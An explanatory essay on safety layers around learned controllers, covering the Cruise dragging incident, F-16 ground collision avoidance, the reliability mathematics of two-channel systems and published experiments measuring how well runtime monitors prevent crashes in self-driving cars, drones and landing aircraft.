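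A check meant for mechanical problems ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body held back one wheel, and the software classified the mismatch in wheel rotation as a malfunction. It began to stop the taxi four seconds after the pullover started. Koopman notes that without this check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The layer limited the harm by luck, like the robot that avoided a pothole because it braked for a cyclist.

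The case is strong evidence that an automatic safety response can do harm, but the investigation does not establish that the response logic consisted of handwritten rules. Exponent states that the taxi's prediction software was a deep learning model. It describes the collision protocol as a threshold for detecting an impact, followed by a severity level and a prescribed manoeuvre, both of which depend on the type of object and the location of the impact. That sounds like a table of written rules, but the published version omits many of the details and does not specify whether engineers wrote the logic or a system learned part of it.

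### What Cruise changed

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not told the regulator clearly about the dragging. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their collision detection software so that a taxi would stay stationary after a crash like this one.

Staying still is acceptable whether the person is in front of the car, beside it or underneath, so the car doesn't have to work out where the person is, the task its sensors were least able to do. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should at least wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear. In San Francisco, remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. When rescuers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep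 the car where it was.

The pullover had a reasonable purpose, since stranded Cruise taxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. The company had been heavily criticised for this, and Koopman suggests that the pressure may have influenced the design. But after a collision, waiting a minute usually delays other drivers only a little, while a wrong movement can kill someone. A rule that clears the lane quickly after a flat tyre can therefore be a poor rule after an impact with an unidentified object.

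### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Engineers had faced similar trade-offs with human pilots. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged fighter aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or no longer know which way is up. In 2014, the US Air Force began to equip its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up sharply and then returns control to the pilot.

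Its designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid the ground, which is the system's purpose. The first requirement implies that the system should not intervene when its data are unreliable, because a sudden pull-up can itself endanger the aircraft. The second means that it has to wait until after an alert pilot would have begun to recover. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they might switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

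This order means accepting that the system will fail to prevent some crashes that a more aggressive design would have prevented, but the system has still saved lives. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. By 2019, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. This count covers only the benefit side of the calculation above, but individual saves can be unusually clear, since an unconscious pilot could not have recovered alone.

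The designers could set the trigger late because they were able to study when alert pilots begin to pull up. There is no such dependable reference point for learned controllers. A planner that hasn't braked with 46 metres left may be about to change lanes or may not have detected the stopped car, and its proposed action can look the same in both cases.

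## Why the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Serious accidents are so rare that road tests can hardly establish how often a self-driving car will have one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car has fewer than one accident per million kilometres, a company would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without an accident, and start again each time it retrained the controller. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call "illusory" the reasoning that a company could shorten this testing by testing the learned controller and the safety layer separately and multiplying their failure rates.

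Suppose tests of the controller alone show that it creates at most one demand per 10,000 kilometres, and simulations show that the layer has at least 99 per cent coverage, so it fails in at most 1 demand out of 100. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one accident per million kilometres. These tests are also much shorter than testing the whole system for that accident rate. About 30,000 kilometres without a demand would support the controller's figure, and 300 simulated demands without a failure would support the layer's. After retraining the controller, the company would have to repeat only the 30,000 kilometres.

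The multiplication is correct if 99 per cent is the layer's coverage for the demands that this controller creates, but that coverage can change when the controller does. Suppose 99 of every 100 simulated demands involve a stopped car, which the layer always handles, and one involves a crossing cyclist, which it never handles. Its measured coverage is 99 per cent. If the company then trains a controller that brakes for every stopped car and fails only with cyclists, the unchanged layer's coverage drops to zero.

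### Situations that are hard for both

Multiplying the two failure rates can also give the wrong answer without any retraining. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider systems with two channels, A and B, either of which can prevent harm on its own. A can stand for the learned controller and B for the safety layer. Some situations are harder than others, so if A fails, the situation is probably a hard one, and B is more likely to fail too.

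Suppose 10 per cent of dangerous situations occur in heavy rain. Each channel fails in 9.1 per cent of the situations in rain and 0.1 per cent of those in dry weather, which averages 1 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 1 joint failure per 10,000 situations. But even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather, both fail in about 8.3 situations per 10,000, nearly all of them in the rain. In general,

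P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities in each kind of situation. The covariance is positive if the channels tend to fail in the same kinds of situation. In the rain example it is about 7.3 per 10,000, far more than the product p_A p_B.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, careful experiments have repeatedly shown that engineers can't assume separately developed programs fail independently. A second channel can still help a lot. In the rain example, adding one makes failure about 12 times rarer, whereas multiplying the two failure rates would predict 100 times.

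The covariance between the two components' failures can be negative in theory. A layer with a good radar might work best in the fog where the controller's camera fails, and both would then fail together less often than the product of their failure rates. But Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system. Even with separate sensors, a child who runs out a few metres ahead is hard for any controller and any layer to handle.

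### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. Their idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The other system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

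They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it isn't. This gives the bound

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once both probabilities are known, because whether B is perfect is fixed by its design and doesn't vary between situations.

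*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this independence with two urns. Each ball in the first urn is a situation the system might meet, and it is black if A fails in that situation. Each ball in the second is a program that B's developers might have written, and it is black if the program is faulty. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

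If the learned controller (A) fails in 1 situation out of 1,000 and the probability that the safety layer (B) is imperfect is 1 in 100, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000. After retraining A, engineers have to measure its failure probability again, but they can keep the old figure for B, because changing A can't introduce a fault into B's design.

### What the bound leaves out

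The two channels may share a sensor, or rest on the same misunderstanding of what is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that a common cause makes both fail. They suggest 0.00001 for C, partly because guidance for British nuclear plants recommends against claiming less. With the figures above, adding C doubles the total to about 0.00002. Improving either channel can at most halve that total, because C stays the same.

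One example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer responsible for moving fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Because one of them was still wrongly classed as healthy, both the fuel transfer and the warning failed.

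Multiplying is also risky when assessors are unsure of the two probabilities. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 situations, and equally confident that the probability of a fault in B is below 1 in 100. Multiplying these bounds gives 1 in 10 million. But the assessor could be wrong about both at once, and in the worst case A always fails and B is certainly faulty. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that, without further information, the assessor can conclude only that the average failure probability is at most about 5 per cent.

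The bound is much lower if the assessor can rule out extreme values. If the assessor is certain that A fails no more than once in 1,000 situations and that the probability of a fault in B is no more than 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 5 in a million. (The paper's worked example gives 10 in a million, but its formula gives 5 in a million.) Most of the remaining risk comes from the assessor's doubt, so further tests that reduce that doubt may be more valuable than a slightly better layer.

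Perfection is also hard to demonstrate, because a channel that has never failed in testing may just be very reliable. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace it with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure on each demand below some tiny number ε. For a reactor that needs about 100 emergency shutdowns in its lifetime, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 per cent chance that the channel never fails. A fleet of cars might produce a million demands, and the same chance would then require an ε of about 1 in 100 million.

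Finally, a layer can follow its rule perfectly when the rule is wrong for the situation. In 1997, while the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor reset part of the electronics and blanked their main displays. Its rule treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers can claim perfection only for how a monitor applies its rule. How well the rule identifies danger varies with the situation, so it needs its own reliability figure.

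### Adding partial scope to the bound

Under Littlewood and Rushby's definition, a layer that has no rule for cyclists is certainly imperfect if cyclists are among the dangers it has to handle. The bound then equals A's failure probability and gives the layer no credit at all. Engineers can give a partial layer some credit by counting the failures outside its scope separately. Littlewood and Rushby don't make this calculation, but it needs only one extra term. If u is the share of A's failures that fall outside B's scope, and p_B is now the probability that B has a fault within its scope, then

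P(system fails) ≤ p_A × [u + (1 − u) × p_B].

With p_A = 0.001, p_B = 0.01 and u = 5 per cent, the bound is 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.00006. This is about six times the 0.00001 that the original formula gives with full scope. Failures outside the scope account for 0.00005 of the bound.

Verifying the existing rules more thoroughly hardly helps here. If engineers reduce p_B from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound only falls from about 0.00006 to 0.00005. Halving u instead would lower it to about 0.000035. But u also depends on the controller. If the controller learns to handle most of the situations for which the layer has rules, u rises, and the company can no longer reuse the layer's old figures.

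### How retraining changes the mix of demands

The effect of retraining is easier to follow if engineers sort demands by type of hazard. Let d_i be the rate of demands of type i, and c_i the layer's coverage for that type. The accident rate is

Σ d_i × (1 − c_i).

Suppose a car places 100 demands on the safety layer per million kilometres because of stopped vehicles and 5 because of crossing cyclists. The layer covers 95 per cent of the demands involving stopped vehicles and 20 per cent of those involving cyclists. After retraining, the controller is much better at spotting stopped vehicles, but it also drives faster through side streets, so it has more dangerous encounters with cyclists.

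| Per million kilometres | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Demands with stopped vehicles | 100 | 10 |
| Demands with cyclists | 5 | 12 |
| All demands | 105 | 22 |
| Accidents with stopped vehicles | 5 | 0.5 |
| Accidents with cyclists | 4 | 9.6 |
| All accidents | 9 | 10.1 |
| Overall coverage | 91% | 54% |

The controller creates about a fifth as many demands as before, yet the car has more accidents. If the company multiplied the new demand rate by the layer's old failure rate, it would expect 1.9 accidents per million kilometres, less than a fifth of the actual rate.

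Coverage can fall even when accidents become less common. If the cyclist demands had stayed at 5, overall coverage would have fallen to 70 per cent, but accidents would have halved to 4.5. As long as coverage for each type stays the same, accidents can increase only if at least one type of demand becomes more common. A company could therefore check each type separately after retraining instead of relying on the total.

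A category such as "stopped vehicles" can contain both easier and harder cases, from a car on a straight road in daylight to an overturned lorry just beyond a bend. If retraining removes mostly the easy cases, the layer's coverage for stopped vehicles also falls. Finer categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer demands from which to estimate coverage.

### The experiment with a simulated car

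Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this can happen in practice. They trained a neural network by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved the network at five stages of training, which gave them five controllers.

The safety monitor contained no machine learning and used lidar, which the controllers did not. It compared two consecutive lidar measurements to track objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and it triggered emergency braking if the car was about to get too close to an object to stop in time. The monitor stayed the same throughout, so any change in its coverage had to come from the controllers.

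Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four traffic levels and four random variations. The lightest traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A drive without the monitor ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

Terrosi and colleagues then replayed each recorded drive with the monitor. The simulator repeated the controller's recorded actions and logged the monitor's alerts throughout, but let the alerts trigger the brakes only in the last two seconds before the known crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard that caused the original crash. If braking in those two seconds prevented the collision, the monitor had averted that crash. Each pair of drives showed what would have happened without the layer, which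 nobody can observe on a real road.

The table gives the crashes per kilometre for each controller, first without the monitor and then with it.

| Traffic | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 | Controller 4 | Controller 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.95 → 0.228 | 0.50 → 0.120 | 0.66 → 0.205 | 0.54 → 0.151 | 0.29 → 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.95 → 0.257 | 0.48 → 0.130 | 0.68 → 0.204 | 0.64 → 0.218 | 0.32 → 0.147 |
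| More vehicles | 0.96 → 0.278 | 0.69 → 0.173 | 0.76 → 0.220 | 0.79 → 0.213 | 0.51 → 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.97 → 0.262 | 0.74 → 0.192 | 0.79 → 0.237 | 0.80 → 0.240 | 0.55 → 0.220 |

The monitor made every controller safer, but it helped the best one least. Depending on traffic, its coverage was 73 to 76 per cent with controller 2 and 54 to 60 per cent with controller 5. Controller 5 crashed 26 to 42 per cent less often than controller 2 without the monitor, but with the monitor it crashed more often than controller 2 at all four traffic levels, and 18 per cent more often in the scenarios with extra vehicles.

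Averaged over the four traffic levels, controller 5 had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor, compared with 0.154 for controller 2. Engineers who measured the monitor's coverage with controller 2 and assumed that it also applied to controller 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for controller 5, which is 39 per cent below the true rate.

### How far the results reach

The fall in coverage is the stronger of the two findings because it was large, appeared at every traffic level, and occurred without any change to the monitor. The finding that a better controller made the whole car less safe depends on comparing controller 5 with controller 2. The car was safer with controller 5 than with controllers 1, 3 or 4 at every traffic level. In the lightest traffic, the difference between controllers 5 and 2 is small enough to come from rounding in the published figures. The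 paper reports no confidence intervals and only one training run, so it can't show how often training produces such a reversal.

The cars were also extremely unsafe, and even controller 5 without the monitor crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic. Terrosi and colleagues chose immature controllers so they could count many crashes. They warn against applying the numbers to real vehicles and claim only to have shown that the effect exists. A mature controller may already have learned most of the easy cases, and further training could then change the mix of demands more or less than it did here.

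The replay also left out any harm caused by braking for the monitor's false alarms, so the comparison shows only the monitor's benefits. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the simulator's frames, and the rate doubled between controllers 1 and 5 in the two levels with extra vehicles. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1 per cent means an average of one false alarm every ten seconds.

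No replication appears to have been published as of October 2026. Even if the exact numbers don't hold elsewhere, one counterexample is enough to show that engineers can't simply assume the layer's coverage stays the same when the controller changes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that they have to assess the controller and the layer together after each change, which removes most of the shortcut's advantage.

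### Training with the layer switched on

This experiment tested the controllers with a layer that had no part in their training. Many developers keep the layer active during training so that the controller can't crash an expensive robot. The controller may then learn to avoid interventions or to rely on them.

A learned controller might come to rely on its safety filter's corrections. Suppose a robot learns to cross a room, and its filter turns it away whenever it is about to hit a wall. One controller steers round the wall, and another steers straight at it until the filter makes the same turn. Both controllers produce the same path and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the one that steers safely by itself.

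*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller that trains and operates with the same perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best controller that is safe by itself. A perfect filter here blocks every action that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and no others. In simulated tests, the filtered controllers had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of controllers trained without a filter.

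The theorem applies to the actions after filtering, so the controller's own proposals can still be dangerous. It also requires the filter to prevent every failure that matters, which a partial layer by definition doesn't do. A robot could learn to rely on its filter to avoid walls, and then crash in a building whose glass walls the filter's sensors can't detect.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, acknowledge that a controller may come to depend on its filter, but don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on. When they flew a small drone with a controller trained without the filter, the controller and filter interfered with each other so much that the drone followed its path badly. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of each correction,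 so that a controller steering straight at a wall would lose more reward than one that needed only a slight correction.

### Does the controller come to rely on the layer?

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues measured this dependence directly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They used different safety layers or none during training, then tested the controllers with the layer on and off. In the docking tasks, the layer enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached its target. The table shows the success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of layer, which switched to a backup controller.

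| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with layer on | Success with layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the two-dimensional task, controllers trained without a penalty relied heavily on the layer. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it, and it lowered success with the layer on. In three dimensions, controllers trained with a penalty did as well without the layer as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent. Even under identical settings, some became dependent and others did not, depending on the random numbers used in training. A developer therefore can't assume from one successful training run that the next will turn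 out the same way.

Among controllers tested without the layer, the most consistently successful had trained without it and received a penalty for each actual safety violation. Training this way is practical in a simulator but not on a road. If the layer has to stay on during training, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising interventions. They tried only one size of penalty in each environment, so a larger one might further reduce dependence on the layer, or might make the controller too cautious to finish the task.

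Newer work also finds that controllers adapt to their layers, but doesn't settle how. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game and reports that they learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next command. Without the layer and its penalty, they had to issue commands more often, and a measure of how far the system strayed roughly doubled in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The layer may have taught them better control, or they may have relied on it while operating. The test removed the layer from both training and operation, so it can't separate the two explanations.

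Even learning to avoid interventions can lower a partial layer's coverage, as in the retraining example, by removing the demands the layer handles well and leaving the others. When Aksjonov and Kyrki penalised their network for triggering the emergency-braking rules, the penalty gave it no information about dangers those rules did not cover. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alerts in training would make this loss of coverage worse, but they did not test it.

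Reliance on the layer raises coverage instead, but it can be more dangerous. Suppose the controller in the retraining example had instead trained in a simulator where the layer never failed, and had learned to leave stopped vehicles to it. Demands with stopped vehicles might rise from 100 to 1,000 per million kilometres, with those involving cyclists still at 5. On the road, overall coverage would rise from 91 to 95 per cent, but so would accidents, from 9 to 54 per million kilometres. Testing the controller with the layer switched off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, would reveal the extra demands before the car went on the road.

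## Measuring a layer against known failures

Terrosi and colleagues replayed each simulated drive with and without their monitor and counted the crashes. Engineers can test any safety layer this way if they have a set of cases and know how each one ends. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for the comparison: the hazard the layer removes, the hazard that remains, and the useful operation the layer prevents. The measures were designed for monitors of learned perception, such as pedestrian detectors, but they also work for a layer around a planner.

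### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Each test case gets a safety score and a mission score. In the simplest version, the safety score is 1 if nobody comes to harm and 0 if someone does, and the mission score is 1 if the system completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. Let S₀ be the safety score without the layer, S₁ the score with it, and S\* the score of an ideal system whose perception never errs. M₀ and M₁ are the mission scores without and with the layer. Then

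safety gain = average of (S₁ − S₀),

residual hazard = average of (S\* − S₁),

availability cost = average of (M₀ − M₁).

The first two figures add up to the average of S\* − S₀, because S₁ cancels out. That average is the hazard of the system without a layer, so the layer can only move hazard from one figure to the other.

The table shows this for 100 invented trips by a pavement delivery robot. Each trip runs once without the layer and once with it, and any collision or emergency stop ends the delivery.

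| Without the layer | With the layer | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hits someone | Stops in time | 12 |
| Robot hits someone | Alarm comes too late, robot hits someone | 3 |
| Robot hits someone | No alarm, robot hits someone | 5 |
| Robot delivers safely | Stops needlessly, no harm | 9 |
| Robot delivers safely | Stops needlessly, a cyclist crashes into it | 1 |
| Robot delivers safely | No alarm, robot delivers safely | 70 |

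The layer reduces the number of trips that end in harm from 20 to 9, counting the 8 collisions it failed to prevent and the one it caused. If an ideal robot would have harmed nobody, the residual hazard is 0.09. The safety gain is 0.11, because the layer averted 12 harms and added one. The two sum to 0.20, the hazard of the robot alone. The layer also lost 10 deliveries that the robot would have completed, so the availability loss is 0.10. The 12 trips on which the layer stopped the robot in time don't add to this loss, since those deliveries would have failed anyway.

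Residual hazard is narrower than residual risk as ISO/IEC defines it. If a child runs out too close for any robot to stop, the ideal robot hits the child too. S\* is then 0, and the case adds nothing to the residual hazard, even though the child is hurt. The averages also leave out any kind of failure missing from the test set.

### Why detection accuracy can mislead

Developers often score a monitor by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct. The robot's monitor sounds the alarm on 15 of the 20 dangerous trips and stays silent on 70 of the 80 safe ones, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. This figure counts the three late alarms as correct. A monitor that never sounds an alarm would prevent nothing but still score 80 per cent, because it would be correct on every safe trip. A third monitor might stop the robot in time on all 20 dangerous trips but also stop it on 25 safe ones.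 Its accuracy would be only 75 per cent, yet it would leave no residual hazard if its needless stops hurt nobody.

Guerin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars and an emergency brake had to react to a neural network's pedestrian detections. Over 53 runs, they degraded the camera images in 12 ways, such as smoke and sun glare. Their monitor stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

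The monitor was good at detecting the network's errors but much worse at preventing accidents. It caught about three quarters of the errors, and its false alarms amounted to 6.5 per cent of the images. Without the monitor, about 8 of the 53 runs ended in an accident, and it prevented only half of these. It also reduced driving time by 80 per cent, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

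A second test used a drone that had to pick an emergency landing place from an aerial image. The monitor rejected about 80 per cent of the unsafe candidates. However, when Guerin and colleagues scored the place where the drone would finally land, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. When the monitor wrongly rejected a safe place, the drone might have had no better option than to open its parachute where it was, and a score that ignores false alarms leaves out this kind of harm.

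### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the three figures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. The network found 78.1 per cent of the runways in the images (a recall of 0.781), and 86.9 per cent of the boxes it drew matched a runway (a precision of 0.869). A box counted as a match only if it closely overlapped the runway's true outline.

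An image counted as hazardous if the network missed the runway or drew a false box, which gave an initial hazard of 0.202. This is slightly inconsistent with the published recall of 0.781, which implies errors in at least 21.9 per cent of the images because each image contains exactly one runway. An error in this test also need not lead to an accident, since a slightly misplaced box may do no harm and the network may correct the error on the next image.

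The first of the three monitors applies a plain rule about the operational design domain. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude, taken from other sensors, with the range of approaches the engineers designed the system for. The second measures four properties of the image, including its brightness and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third stores the ranges of values that appeared in the network's last layer during correct detections, and raises an alarm when new values fall outside them.

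The last column of the table divides the hazardous images each monitor rejected by all the images it rejected.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Network values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
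| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, and the figures support this. If the monitors missed errors independently, 49 per cent of the errors would get past all three, and 52 per cent did.

The result is much less impressive once lost availability is taken into account. The three monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images to catch 48 per cent of the errors, whereas random rejection at the same rate would catch 41 per cent. Among the images that passed all three checks, the network was still wrong in 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before. Only the third monitor did much better than random rejection. The first is defensible on other grounds, since an aircraft outside its approved approach arguably shouldn't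 rely on the network even when the network is right. On that view, part of the lost availability results from limits the designers set themselves.

### What happens when the images are corrupted

Dario and colleagues then degraded every test image in five ways, each at three strengths. The table gives three examples, as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Errors caught by image properties | Correct results lost to image properties | Errors caught by network values |
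|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 |

In heavy noise, the image-property monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. In light noise, it rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, although the network was right on 68 per cent. Dario and colleagues accept this because such images are rare in practice. Frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor caught only about one error in six, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties the monitor measures.

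The monitor that did best on clean images caught only 6 per cent of the errors under heavy noise. It relies on values inside the network, and whatever disturbs the network can disturb those values too. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to this monitor.

The written operational design domain excludes fog, but the first monitor could not enforce that limit. The image data contained no weather reports, so the monitor could check only position and attitude. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

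### A learned planner with a rule-based fallback

The landing test scored single images, but an earlier test measured whether a layer prevents collisions over a longer stretch of driving. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a car from Toyota's self-driving division whose neural network learned to drive from 300 hours of human driving. The layer, a gate with a fallback, checked each planned path against the car's physical limits, traffic rules and the predicted positions of other road users. If a path failed, the layer generated alternatives that kept to the lane, including an emergency stop, and chose the acceptable one closest to the network's plan.

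They tested it in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving from Palo Alto and San Francisco, cut into 25-second scenes. The simulated car drove itself, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid it. They counted a collision whenever the simulated car came within 5 centimetres of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the layer | Change |
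|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving much more slowly than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

The paper reports collision rates but not counts. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, they would have driven about 1,200 miles in the 80 hours, and the rates would correspond to roughly 110 collisions without the layer and five or six with it. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rate with the layer would be based on so few collisions that the true rate could easily be half or twice the reported one.

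Vitelli and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to two causes, but don't state how many each produced. The layer had no rule that kept the car away from lane boundaries, and an existing rule relied on predictions of other drivers without fully allowing for errors in them. In their example, the car was already close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path left too little space between them.

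Some failures probably also did not show up in the simulation. Its scenes came from the recording car's perception output, so the simulated car could not hit an object that the perception software had missed. The result therefore applies to planning errors in a simulation where perception is always correct.

Vitelli and colleagues also drove the car for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The layer was in control 7.9 per cent of the time. The test shows the system could operate in city traffic, but it was too short to confirm the collision rate. At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, the chance of no collisions in 150 miles is about 50 per cent.

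They report that collisions with the layer stayed close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, and conclude that a team could safely deploy such immature planners. This seems to conflict with the finding by Terrosi and colleagues that a monitor's coverage depends on the controller. The two results may be compatible, since a doubling from a very low rate still looks close to zero on a chart. But supporting the conclusion about safe deployment requires the actual collision counts for each network.

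### A collision monitor tested in staged emergencies

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller reduction from a very different test. An end-to-end planner is one large network that turns camera images into a driving path. Xiong and colleagues added a second, smaller network that uses the planner's internal values and predictions to estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision. When the estimate exceeded a threshold, the car braked to a stop.

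The paper compared its learned monitor with a rule that sounded the alarm when the planned path came within a metre of another road user's predicted position. The tests used a simulator that stages near-crashes, with 50 runs of each of 20 setups. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Type of emergency | No monitor | Learned monitor | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
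| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2 | 55.6 | 81.6 |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| Average of the three | 63.9 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The learned monitor reduced the average collision rate by 63 per cent, and the rule reduced it by 48 per cent. SafetyNet's 95 per cent does not show that it is the better layer, because that figure comes from ordinary city driving, where most of the network's errors may have been easy to correct, such as cutting a corner too closely. Xiong and colleagues tested emergencies in which the planner alone crashed in most runs. The planners, the definitions of a collision and the available responses also differed.

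The percentage of collisions a layer prevents can depend heavily on the mix of test cases. The learned monitor prevented 98 per cent of the collisions with stationary obstacles but only 35 per cent of those with oncoming vehicles. It would have looked better than SafetyNet in a test with only stationary obstacles. Its average of 63 per cent weights the three collision types equally, rather than by how often they occur on the road.

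Staged emergencies also can't be used to measure the harm done by false alarms, because every run contains a real danger. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested the monitor on recordings of ordinary driving with four planners, where it had to predict when a planned path would come within a metre of another road user. At one false alarm every two minutes, it detected between 34 and 54 per cent of these episodes, depending on the planner, and at one every 30 seconds it detected between 71 and 84 per cent. A car that braked to a stop that often would be useless, and Xiong and colleagues don't claim that the monitor is ready for the road.

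Between 11 and 21 per cent of the predicted collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. The rule can't respond to these objects because it has no position to check. The learned monitor sometimes can, since the planner's internal values may contain traces of an object that its final output omits. But when Xiong and colleagues limited the monitor's false alarms, it detected few of these cases with the planner from the staged emergencies.

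### Why a layer's own log cannot reveal its gaps

All of these tests need someone to know what would count as harm, independently of the layer's verdict. Once a system is operating, the easiest record to collect is the layer's log, which gets an entry whenever a rule detects a violation. On the 100 robot trips, the log would contain 25 entries, with nothing to distinguish the 15 necessary alarms from the 10 needless ones. It would not include the five collisions that happened without an alarm.

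Counting log entries can make a worse layer look better, since a layer with no rules would log nothing. If engineers deleted the robot's rule for cyclists, the log would get shorter, and a manager might take that as a sign of safer driving.

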